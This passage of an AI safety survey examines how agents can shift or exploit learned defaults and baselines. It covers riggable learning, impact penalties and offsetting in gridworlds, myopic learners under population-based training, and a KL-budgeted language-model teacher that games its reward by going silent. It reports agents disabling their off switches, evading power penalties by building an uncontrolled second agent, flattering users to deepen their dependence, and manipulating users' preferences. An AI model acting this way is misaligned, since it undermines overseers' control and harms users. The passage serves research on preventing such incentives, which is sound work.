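which is 2.36 at 50%, 2.90 at 90% and 1.07 at 10%. Looking in the files gives an average of 1.98, so the assistant would give up as much as 0.37 to avoid finding out. The formula is concave in *b*, which means that a blurred default never costs such an agent anything and usually helps it. An agent like this can gain from staying ignorant of what people would do, even when it has no way to change what they would do.

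### A test on a diagram

A designer who can't calculate expected defaults can often still draw what affects what. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use causal influence diagrams, in which one kind of node stands for the agent's decision, another for its score and a third for everything else, and arrows stand for causal effects. The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable *X* if its decision can change its score by way of *X*. More exactly, let U_{X_d} be the score when *X* takes the value that decision *d* would give it and nothing else responds to *d*. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy π* and some decision *d*,

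$$E_{\pi^*}\big[U_{X_d} \mid \text{observations}\big] \neq E_{\pi^*}\big[U \mid \text{observations}\big].$$

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through *X* to the score. For the assistant, the path runs from the time of the question to the supervisor's answer, then to the default, then to the month's score. The assistant would also benefit from changing what its supervisor thought last year, but it has no control incentive over those past views because its decision can't affect them.

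The absence of a path guarantees that there is no incentive, but a path doesn't prove that there is one, because the incentive may vanish for particular numerical values. The test also catches the swapped labels, which the riggability condition misses. It doesn't measure the strength of the incentive, so it gives the same result for a default that lasts a month as for one that lasts a day. The designer has to know the causal structure. She also has to specify a policy for all later decisions, because the theorem covers only one.

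*MONA* (2025) applies the test to a training method that scores each action on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. An agent trained this way has a control incentive on the current step's state, reward and approval, but not on anything later. An ordinary reinforcement learner also has one on every later state and reward. The agent trained with approval would therefore have no incentive to shift next month's default. But if the designer estimated that default from the same approvals, the agent's efforts to win approval would still make it drift.

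The diagram test deliberately ignores side effects that don't feed into the score, so it doesn't detect drift. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader definition, under which an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes a person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. If this definition is applied to defaults, the myopic watering program that drifts into a new schedule fails it, even though the program passes the diagram test. The diagram test is the better guide to what an agent will go out of its way to do, while the broader definition is the better guide to where the default will end up. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) supports this use of the diagram test by proving that an agent can bring about an outcome intentionally only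 if there is the kind of path the test looks for.

### Five designs compared

A designer can break the path at several points. The table shows, for five designs, the assistant's net gain from delaying its monthly question until the evening. With no protection, the gain is +0.8.

| Design | Gain from asking in the evening | What the agent can still move | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the default at a date | −0.2 | The person, before the next update | The default goes out of date |
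| Learn only from the demonstrator's choices | +0.8 | When she chooses, and about what | Leaves this incentive in place |
| Counterfactual default | −0.2 | Nothing in the default | Needs a model of a world without the agent |
| Ignore the path through the default | −0.2 | The default, by accident | Needs a similar model and allows drift |
| Reset every three days | −0.05 | The default between resets | Discards what the agent learned |

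#### Freezing the default

If the designer uses last year's morning answers and never updates them, the assistant's decisions cannot affect its default. As the voting models showed, a fixed default can do better or worse than a moving one, depending on where the designer fixes it.

The records also have to predate the agent's influence. Everitt and colleagues discuss a recommender system that earns more clicks by making its users emotional and therefore predictable. They propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user predicts. That model has to predict what the user would have clicked before earlier posts changed them. They suggest training the model to predict the clicks each post would get if the system offered that post on its own.

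When the designer updates the records, the agent can regain an incentive to influence the person. Carroll and colleagues describe Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material. A system that serves Bob's initial preferences leaves him alone if he starts out sceptical. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one and pulls him back if he drifts away. Retraining the system on his latest views may not help, since Bob may ask for more conspiracy material. Similarly, an email assistant whose records are updated yearly could spend the year getting its supervisor used to replies that go out without review, and the new records would then show that she approves.

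The choice of date is harder if the demonstrator is still learning the job. An early date preserves her beginner's mistakes, but a late one gives the agent more time to influence her. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer the goals of someone who improves with practice in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. The usual methods assume near-optimal behaviour from the start. They prove guarantees for some methods and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

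#### Learning only from the demonstrator's choices

The conservative imitator learns only from the demonstrator's choices, so an agent built on it can't add its own behaviour to the data its default is learned from. This doesn't solve the problem in the evening question, because every answer the assistant collects really does come from the supervisor.

An imitator that makes finer distinctions helps more. The conservative imitator's models can use the whole history, including the time of day, so an evening answer need not change its predictions of her morning answers. The assistant could still save its doubtful emails for the evening, when the default is "send" 70% of the time. This would exploit her habits without changing the default.

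Only an optimiser trained against the imitator would save emails for the evening, since the imitator has no score to raise. Cohen and colleagues make explicit that the imitator's safety guarantee also assumes the demonstrator responds to an event in the same way whoever caused it. That assumption fails if a supervisor checks a colleague's drafts more carefully than the assistant's.

A simple fix for the example is to choose the time of each question at random. If mornings and evenings are equally likely, the expected probability of "send" is 45% whatever the assistant does. In 2020, Uesato and colleagues proposed a similar method for rewards, in which the overseer gives feedback on a different action from the one the agent took. Neither method stops the assistant from trying to change the supervisor's opinions between questions.

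#### A counterfactual default

The default can instead be whatever the demonstrator would have done if the agent had never acted. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward written in an envelope an hour ago can't influence its goal. An agent told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can, by writing the contents itself. An agent told to maximise what the envelope *would* have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on can't influence its goal either, because a note it writes itself is no evidence of what would have been there.

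Formally, the designer picks a policy π₀ that she trusts, such as "do nothing" or "ask in the morning", and defines the right default in each environment as the one that π₀ would have led to:

$$\eta_{\pi_0}(a \mid \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\,\rho(a \mid h).$$

This makes any learning process uninfluenceable. The assistant may still ask in the evening, but it has to treat the answer as evidence of what the supervisor would have said in the morning. Suppose she is never stricter in the evening, so whenever she would say "send" in the morning, she would also say it that evening. If she says "send" in the evening, the probability that she would have said it in the morning is then 0.2/0.7, about 29%. If she says "wait" in the evening, she would also have said "wait" in the morning. The expected default is 0.7 × 0.29, or 20%, the same as asking in the morning gives, and the assistant loses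 0.2 by delaying the question.

This is the cleanest of the five designs in theory and probably the hardest to build. The agent never observes the world in which it did nothing. If the assistant had never acted, the supervisor might have had to answer every customer herself and been too busy to review anything. Armstrong and colleagues point out that "asking" and "parent" would have to be defined in advance, and that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. So a designer who wants to be able to correct the default later has to give up some of the protection.

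Carroll and colleagues find another drawback to judging a system by the preferences people would have had without it. With this method, the system no longer aims to help people become better than they would have been anyway, which may be the main purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

#### Ignoring the path through the default

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, leave the world as it is and change what counts towards the agent's score. They call a variable *delicate* if it is hard to say what value it should have and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it. A learned default fits that description. The agent scores each action *a* as if the delicate variable *Z* had taken the value it would have had under some reference action *a*₀:

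$$U_{\pi,\,Z_{a_0},\,a}.$$

In their example, an agent wants an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and an ordinary agent would push her into the river. The modified agent scores the short way as if she were still standing there, which makes it worth nothing, so it goes the long way. If she falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way. It responds to changes in the delicate variable but gains nothing by causing them. Similarly, the email assistant would score an evening question as if the answer had come in the morning, so the gain would vanish.

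The method needs a reference action and a reference policy for later steps, so the designer has to supply a new default to remove the incentive to shift the learned one. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating *Z* under a trusted policy, forecasting how *Z* usually develops, or holding *Z* fixed at its present value. Their scheme then covers several earlier proposals. A frozen model corresponds to holding *Z* fixed, and a counterfactual default corresponds to simulating the trusted policy. Beyond a single time step, no experiment can estimate these effects without further assumptions, so in practice the designer needs a good simulator.

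The other weakness is that the default can drift even when the agent has no incentive to influence it. Farquhar and colleagues stress that removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate variable is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it rarely do harm. In their simulated recommender, users' tastes kept drifting after the incentive was removed, though more slowly. Similarly, an email assistant that was busy every morning would ask in the evening without intending to change its default. Its default would still move to 70% "send", whereas a counterfactual default would stay the same.

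#### Resetting the default

A reset returns the default to its original setting at regular intervals. In the email example, asking in the evening raises the chance of "send" by 0.5, which is worth 0.05 a day, but holding the question back until then loses 0.2. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the default lasts more than four days. The assistant asks in the morning if the default is reset every three days, but goes back to asking in the evening if it is reset every five.

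*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) finds a similar threshold in a model of an assistant that advises a person over many rounds. Each round, the assistant can answer as helpfully as possible or flatter the person, which is slightly less useful but makes the person more dependent on its advice. In one setting, with a discount of 5% per round, the best strategy includes flattery if sessions last 16 rounds but not if they last 15. If flattery is just as useful as the most helpful answer, the threshold disappears and flattery is worthwhile however short-sighted the assistant is. Likewise, if the evening question had no downside for the email assistant, no reset interval would be short enough to remove the incentive to ask it.

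Such thresholds are fragile because they depend on gains and losses that the designer has to estimate. A reset also has to be complete. Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between groups of users so that no learner would benefit from the changes it had caused. Farquhar and colleagues note that each learner returned to the same users every few steps, so the moves weakened the incentive but did not remove it.

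Resetting the default is different from making the agent myopic. Carroll and colleagues point out that a shorter planning horizon rules out slow influence and makes other influence not worth the effort, but can also hide the costs of influence. A recommender that looks one step ahead shows clickbait because it doesn't count the trust it will lose, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. An agent with a resetting default can still plan ahead and count that loss.

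### Permitting some influence

It isn't clear how strongly current training rewards influence over people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tests this by drawing several answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and keeping the one scored highest by a preference model, the kind of model that scores an AI assistant's answers during training. The chosen answer sometimes could disempower the user even when a harmless one was available, but the preference model didn't strongly favor such answers. The prompts were synthetic, so this is weak evidence about ordinary use, but it suggests that the incentive exists and that people's short-term approval is one source of it.

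Removing all influence may be the wrong aim, and Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for agents whose users' preferences can change. One of them is the unanimity rule in another setting. A policy π is *unambiguously desirable* if it is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences θ that the person could come to have:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta.$$

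The person's possible future selves replace the plausible models, and inaction is the default. For Bob, the only policy that passes is to do nothing, because the sceptical Bob and the conspiracy theorist disagree about everything else. The other seven objectives can all produce a policy that is worse than inaction for one of the selves. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The condition also gets stricter as systems get better at persuasion, because any self that the system could bring about can rule out a policy.

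*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits instead of a ban, with one cap on how far a system may shift a person's preferences over a period and another on how fast. The same caps could apply to a learned default. If the assistant's probability of "send" could rise by no more than 0.05 in a month, the assistant would gain at most 0.1 by asking in the evening, less than the 0.2 it would lose. A limit on speed alone wouldn't be enough, because small monthly steps add up. The designer also has to choose a baseline for measuring the shift. In *Constructive Alignment*, the baseline depends on the setting. It may be minimal intervention in some settings, and in education it may be what a human tutor would have done.

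## Experiments on agents that can move or exploit their own baseline

Measuring how far an agent has shifted something requires a baseline, and in experiments agents have exploited badly chosen ones. The earliest of these experiments came from attempts to prevent side effects, such as an agent breaking a vase because it stood on the shortest route across a room. Researchers subtracted an *impact penalty* from the agent's reward, which grows with the difference between the world as it is and a baseline state of the world:

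$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here *s* is the actual state, *s*′ the baseline state, *d* the difference between them and β the weight of the penalty. The baseline is a state of the world, but designers usually derive it from a default action, which is to do nothing.

### Saving a vase and then breaking it

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compared three baselines. The *starting-state* baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything. The *stepwise* baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues adopted it in a later version of their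 paper.

In one test, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. Because the vase would have broken without the agent, an intact vase counts as a departure from the inaction baseline at every step. The agent therefore takes the vase off the belt, collects its reward, puts the vase back and lets it break. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*.

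Suppose the penalty is 1 for every step the vase is off the belt, and the agent lifts it with 15 steps to go. Leaving the vase on the floor earns 50 − 15 = 35, while putting it back after two steps earns 48. A smaller penalty narrows the gap but doesn't reverse it, because the agent earns nothing more for keeping the vase intact. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent 1 for lifting the vase and would penalize it another 1 for putting it back. The agent therefore leaves the vase on the floor, which earns 49 rather than 48.

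Krakovna and colleagues used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward each action leads to in each situation. They trained every agent for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that produced the best behaviour. They judged behaviour by a score hidden from the agent, with 1 for the desired behaviour and 0 for the undesired behaviour. Even after this tuning, agents with penalties based on how quickly they could reach other states scored 0 with the inaction baseline. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98, so the penalty caused the kind of damage it was supposed to prevent.

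Offsetting disappeared when the penalty counted only losses the agent could never reverse. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so the agent received no penalty for it and had nothing to offset.

The starting-state baseline caused a different problem. In another test, a belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, and the agent can reach its goal equally quickly with or without touching the dish. Under two of the three measures of difference, agents with the starting-state baseline took the sushi off the belt, because the person eating it would have changed the world from how it began. (The third measure was already at its maximum whatever the agent did, so it gave the agent no reason to interfere.) Turner and colleagues ran a similar test with a pallet moving towards a person and found the same pattern:

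| Baseline | Vase on a belt | Sushi or pallet moving towards a person |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Saves the vase | Interferes |
| Inaction | Saves the vase, then breaks it | Leaves it alone |
| Stepwise | Saves the vase | Leaves it alone |

Turner and colleagues measured impact as the change in the agent's ability to pursue 30 randomly generated goals, and found that as few as five goals were enough. They ran five tests, including one in which the agent could disable its own off switch. Only a planning agent that used the stepwise baseline and a penalty on both gains and losses in ability passed all five. Agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, since an agent that stays on can do more than one that has shut down. Krakovna and colleagues got the same result with loss-only penalties and the inaction baseline.

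These results come from very small grids, and the planning agents and baseline calculations relied on a perfect model of what would happen if the agent did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues present the results as a proof of concept.

#### What the stepwise baseline accepts

Offsetting occurs when a fixed default gives the agent an incentive to undo its own work. The agent has no incentive to shift this default, because nothing it does can change what would have happened without it. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to offset but allows drift, because whatever the agent has already done becomes part of the reference for its next action.

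Krakovna and colleagues themselves noticed that an agent can put an intact vase on the belt with little penalty, because the vase is still intact one step later. By the time the vase breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. They propose simulating the future from both states, with the agent doing nothing in either, and comparing the two futures. The agent is then penalized for the broken vase when it puts the vase on the belt. It is still penalized only once, and if the penalty covers gains as well as losses, it is penalized again for repairing any damage.

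The agent is still penalized for this kind of drift. If the environment changes only when the agent acts, doing damage in small stages incurs at least as much total penalty as doing it all at once, because the differences add up. A KL penalty against the agent's own previous policy doesn't guarantee this. In the earlier example, where an action's probability rose from one in a million to 99.8% over 20 rounds, the divergences for all the rounds add up to about 0.5 nats, while a single jump from the original policy would have a divergence of 13.8 nats.

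Later critics have focused on what the stepwise baseline fails to encourage. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline and simulated futures, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so it gains nothing by closing it, even though the designer wants it to. Lindner and colleagues suggest that undoing a step on the way to the goal, such as opening the door, is usually good, while undoing the result of the task, such as saving a vase, is usually bad.

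In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues proposed allowing all offsetting and rewarding the agent in every state where the task remains complete. Lindner and colleagues argue that a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its task may also make it ignore side effects. They add that some tasks never reach a finished state, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. They conclude that offsetting is still an unsolved problem.

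Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, consider a compromise in which the agent plans several steps together and compares the whole plan with doing nothing over the same period. Such an agent has a reason to close a door it has just opened, but no reason to reverse something it did long ago, which other people may since have relied on in making decisions.

Doing nothing is also a poor baseline for a moving car. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a self-driving car would incur no stepwise penalty for spilling coffee on its seats if doing nothing would have caused a crash. In environments where small disturbances grow quickly, Lindner and colleagues expect every action to look like a large departure from inaction. The agent would then do nothing unless the designer weakened the penalty enough for it to act, in which case it would cause side effects that the penalty no longer deterred.

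Naiff and Goel also report a way around penalties that limit an agent's gains in ability. The agent builds a second agent that it doesn't control. The penalty measures only what the first agent can do, so the second can gain power without triggering it. The trick doesn't work against penalties on *losing* ability. These results are arguments and constructed examples, and nobody in this exchange measured how often a trained agent would find such workarounds.

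### Choosing which parent to ask

The agents in the vase experiments couldn't change what would have happened without them. Armstrong and colleagues tested agents whose choices affected what they learned, using the example of the child who asks a parent which career to follow. The agent moves on a 4-by-3 grid. A pile of money, worth 10 to a banker, is one step north, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, is one step south. The father is one step west and the mother is two steps east. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The first parent the agent reaches determines its career, and if it asks neither, its reward is the average of the banker's and the doctor's rewards.

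Armstrong and colleagues stipulated that the mother's answer was the correct one. They compared an ordinary agent with a counterfactual one, which always uses the answer the mother would give. They ran Q-learning 1,000 times for each setting. The table gives the values of the best policies:

| What the agent expects the parents to say | Ordinary agent, by the reward it learned | Ordinary agent, by the correct reward | Counterfactual agent |
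|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either, independently | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, equally likely to be either | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the learning process is riggable. The ordinary agent already knows what the mother will say, but her answer counts only after it has asked her. It therefore walks to her and back before fetching the money, a detour that lowers its reward by 0.4. This is an incentive in the full sense, because the agent chooses whom to ask in order to get a particular answer.

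The incentive does more damage when both parents would say "doctor". The ordinary agent avoids them and takes the money. This scores 4.9 under its own undecided reward but −0.1 under the correct reward, since a doctor has no use for the money. In the earlier example of the lenient or strict supervisor, the agent could also gain from not finding out what people would do.

When the parents answer independently, the process is unriggable but influenceable, and the result looks more like drift. The ordinary agent asks the father because he is nearer, although his answer is no more favourable on average than the mother's. Half the time the parents disagree and the agent pursues the wrong career, so its average reward is nominally 5.2 but actually 2.45. The designer loses more than half the value of the task because of a shortcut worth 0.2 to the agent. If the parents always agree, the process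 is uninfluenceable and the two agents behave identically.

The learning runs add little to the theory. The agent has only 36 combinations of position and belief, so the table can be worked out by hand. The runs confirm that a simple learner finds these policies by trial and error, but it does so by replaying the same situation over many episodes. An assistant that asks its supervisor one question a month gets far less practice. The counterfactual agent's advantage also depends on the assumption that the mother is right.

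### Myopic learners that act as if they planned ahead

A designer might hope to remove such incentives by making the agent myopic. Krueger and colleagues built two simple "unit tests" to see whether a learner that should be myopic stays myopic.

In one test the agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward depends on both moves:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
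|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round, but it lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The previous move therefore works like a default that the agent sets for itself, and an agent that plans ahead would cooperate to improve it. Since the designer wants a myopic agent, cooperating counts as failing the test.

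The other test is a prediction problem. The learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other loses all its randomness at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error now, but removes an error of 1 from the next step if the other number has a variance of 1.

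Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each learner was as myopic as before, but learners in large populations often failed. A learner that happens to cooperate gets better rewards in later rounds, so the training process is more likely to copy it. Failures were more common in larger populations, which contain more unusual learners, and when copying was more frequent.

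#### Two routes to the same failure

To find out why, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer learning process that maximised total reward over each interval. The agents then cooperated only when an interval lasted longer than one step, which suggests that the outer process was responding to the delayed benefit. But population-based training produced failures even when it selected learners after every step.

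The other route is a statistical mistake. A learner that is cooperating now was probably also cooperating a moment ago, so its records mostly pair cooperation with a reward of 0 and defection with a reward of −0.5. This makes cooperation look at least as good as defection, though at any given moment it is worse. A single Q-learner that counted only its immediate reward, with no outer process, made this mistake in three of five runs and cooperated about 80–90% of the time.

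This Q-learner didn't act to improve its next round, but it ended up behaving like an agent that plans for its future default, and a designer who observed only its behaviour couldn't tell the two apart. Setting an agent's horizon to one step therefore doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour.

In the unit tests, rotating the learners through different copies of the environment reduced failures to nearly the level seen in ordinary learners. The exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

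#### Recommending articles

Krueger and colleagues also simulated their main example, the recommender scored on predicting clicks, as a news service. Each type of user has its own interests and loyalty to the service. The system chooses an article for the top position, and the user clicks on something. Seeing an article always increases the user's interest in its topic, and users become more or less loyal depending on how much the top article interested them.

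The experiment consisted of 20 trials with population-based training, using 20 learners each, and 20 matching trials without it. Population-based training raised accuracy faster. It also changed users' interests faster and further, and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated the service.

Most of this change is drift, because the simulation's rules make users change regardless of what the system is trying to do. The evidence of an incentive is that population-based training produced more change than ordinary training at the same accuracy when accuracy was above 60%, though it produced less below 60%. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. The comparison is imperfect because a uniform audience is easier to predict, so some of the accuracy may be a result of the change.

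The pattern also depended on the settings. It held as long as the user types started out roughly equal in number and the mix of users changed faster than their interests did. Rotating the learners had worked in the unit tests but didn't work here.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

The agents described so far used small tables or simple networks. In a 2024 paper, Cohen and colleagues tested a language model under a KL budget. They used Mixtral, an open model they described as nearly state of the art. The agent plays a teacher in a written conversation with a student, which is played by an unmodified copy of Mixtral. After each student reply, a separate program scores how positive the reply sounds, from 0 to 1, and the teacher receives that score as its reward.

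The base distribution is Mixtral's prediction of what the teacher would write next. The agent adjusts these predictions through a single trained layer and has a total budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual method, a fixed penalty per token, but the agent either found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty or, when the penalty was too high, learned nothing. They switched to a hard limit on the total, which they consider more robust than industry practice, and the agent decides how much of its remaining budget to use on each token.

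With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Because rewards are summed, many short, empty exchanges can earn more than a few good ones. If an ordinary exchange took 40 tokens and earned 0.9, five empty exchanges of 8 tokens each would earn 2.5 in the same space. The agent used much of its budget to make the first few replies empty, and continuing the pattern then used very little. It also used some of the budget to switch from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies.

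A budget of 10 nats was too small for the agent to make the change of spacing or force the student to stay silent every time. The agent still used nearly all of it on moving towards silence and had moderate success.

Cohen and colleagues asked another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to compare pairs of transcripts. The percentages show how often it preferred the less optimised teacher, with 95% confidence intervals:

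| Comparison | Less optimised teacher judged "better" | Judged "more complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Mixtral against the 10-nat agent | 84.7% ± 4.1 | 71.0% ± 5.1 |
| Unmodified Mixtral against the 20-nat agent | 88.7% ± 3.6 | 96.0% ± 2.2 |
| 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 82.3% ± 4.3 | 85.7% ± 4.0 |

The default was a good model of human writing and the agent stayed within its budget, but the agent still behaved in a way few teachers would. This is evidence that the restraint was weak.

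Cohen and colleagues also lengthened the conversations to 512 tokens and retrained the agents with the same total divergence budget, which halved the average divergence per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. They advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

Cohen and colleagues also argue that the agent was further from real people than from Mixtral. If Mixtral produces a certain kind of conversation about once in 22,000 times, an agent that always produces that kind has a divergence of 10 nats from Mixtral. They doubt that even one in 22,000 training conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. This is a guess, as they didn't count such conversations.

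#### How much the experiment supports

Cohen and colleagues trained seven agents, three with 20 nats and four with 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent earned much less reward than the others, and they considered it insufficiently optimised. That is reasonable for studying what a well-optimised agent will do, but it leaves the 10-nat results resting on three selected runs, and the same training failed to produce a comparable agent once in four attempts.

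Cohen and colleagues say that they haven't verified the theorem's step from near-optimal behaviour to simple behaviour. Silence is simple and probably close to optimal here, but its optimality isn't what makes it simple. Another scoring program might have favoured something complicated, which a KL budget would have restrained better. They also say that both Mixtral and their training method are too weak to test the theory directly. The experiment also has no equivalent of the first flood, because the agent moved towards silence from the start of the conversation rather than after something unprecedented.

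The experiment also doesn't show whether the teacher had an incentive to shift its default. As with the sluices, each silent turn makes further silence more probable under the base distribution. Because the teacher counts every reward in the conversation equally, it can benefit from using its budget on silence early. But an agent that favoured silence at every turn, regardless of the effect on later predictions, would also use most of its budget early. Repeating the training with a base distribution that ignores the teacher's own earlier turns could separate the two explanations. If the teacher still went silent at the start, its early use of the budget would not depend on reducing the budget needed for later silence.

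## Measurements of the biases a learned default takes from its data

The teacher that learned to say nothing had a default that modelled human writing well, but an optimiser worked against it. A default can also be wrong from the start, because it copies the habits and gaps in the records it learns from. The unanimity rule makes these faults matter more, because models tend to disagree where records are sparse, and the default is also least reliable there.

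### Errors that lead to more errors

An imitator learns from the situations its demonstrator got into. One mistake can put it in a situation the demonstrator never faced, where it has no examples to copy and is more likely to make another mistake. Ross and Bagnell bounded the number of these errors in 2010, in a result that Cohen and colleagues summarise in their work on the conservative imitator. If a run lasts *T* steps and the imitator errs with probability ε per action in situations the demonstrator reaches, its expected number of errors over the run is at most *T*²ε.

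The square comes from a worst case in which the imitator never recovers. It makes its first mistake at step *t* with probability at most ε, and then errs at every remaining step:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) \;=\; \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \;\le\; T^2\varepsilon .$$

With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, isolated mistakes would average 0.1 per run. In the worst case the average is about 5, because roughly one run in ten goes wrong and stays wrong until it ends, which is half its length on average. Doubling the length of the run doubles the number of isolated mistakes but roughly quadruples the worst-case number.

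How close a real imitator comes to the worst case depends on whether it can recover from its mistakes. An overwatered field may return to normal within a few days, but a car that has left the road won't return by itself. Ross and Bagnell devised a training method that lowers the worst-case limit to *T*ε in environments where recovery is more or less possible.

An agent can also reach unfamiliar situations by sometimes leaving its default. Once the watering program has adopted the new schedule, the soil may be wetter than it ever was under the farmer. If the program then falls back on its estimate of what she would do, it will be applying that estimate to conditions she never faced. Testing the estimate on her records would miss this problem, because they don't include soil that wet.

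### A stopped car that stays stopped

Most recorded driving consists of a few simple behaviours, and a program trained to copy it can learn misleading associations. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla and colleagues (2019) trained such programs and found a failure they call the *inertia problem*. When a recorded car is standing still, at a red light for example, it is overwhelmingly likely to be still a moment later. The program learns to associate being stationary with staying stationary, so once it stops it may not start again.

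Suppose a driving log has ten readings for each second and the driver waits 30 seconds at a light. The car stays still in 299 of the 300 readings and pulls away in one. A program that has learned only to keep the car still when it is already still matches the driver in 99.7% of the readings, but it never crosses the junction.

The general fault is *causal confusion*, in which an imitator observes which features of a situation accompany an action but not which of them caused it. De Haan and colleagues, in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), illustrate it with a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. An imitator that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. This rule fits the records very well but is useless on the road, because the light comes on only after someone has braked. An imitator that can't see the dashboard has to watch the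 road, so the extra information makes the imitation worse. De Haan and colleagues found evidence of causal confusion in natural imitation tasks, but tested their remedy only in simpler, artificial ones.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a common version of this problem, in which the misleading feature is the demonstrator's previous action. People usually keep doing what they were just doing, so an imitator can predict their actions well by repeating the last one.

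The usual check, scoring an agent on recorded data, doesn't catch these faults. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) point out in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* that causally confused agents score well on such data but perform badly when in control. They propose varying the system's starting state to learn which features are misleading, then hiding those features from the imitator. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this never hides a feature that influenced the expert. They tested the method on two simple control tasks.

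Driving programs now get stuck less often. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) counts a car as stuck through inertia if it has been still for eight seconds when its time runs out. Adding a training signal about when to stop and when to go nearly eliminated timeouts, although a few cars still got stuck at traffic lights. The movement of other vehicles can prompt a stuck car to set off, so an empty road is a harder test than busy traffic.

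A default that copies the previous action also makes freezing the records insufficient as a protection. Suppose the farmer rarely changes her method, so the imitator learns from her frozen records to predict that each day's action will be the same as the previous day's. Once the program is in charge, the previous day's action is the program's own choice. If it turns on the sprinklers today, its default tomorrow is sprinklers. The program can therefore shift its default even though the records stay fixed, and if it plans ahead, it again has an incentive to do so. To prevent that, the designer also has to keep the program's own actions out of the history the imitator uses to make predictions.

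### Confidence far from the data

Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found that a common type of imitator becomes more certain as it moves away from the demonstrations, when ideally it would become less certain. This imitator is a neural network trained to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible. For each situation, it gives an average action and a variance, which measures how widely the demonstrator's actions are likely to spread around that average.

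In a simulated task with a robotic hand and a door, the learned default's variance was small near the demonstrations and almost zero away from them, so the default was most confident where it had no evidence. Its variance away from the demonstrations also kept falling as training went on. Training fits the network only to the demonstrations, and nothing in it corrects false confidence elsewhere.

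The effect on a KL penalty is dramatic. If the default has average μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ (the square root of the variance), and the agent has average μ and standard deviation σ, then

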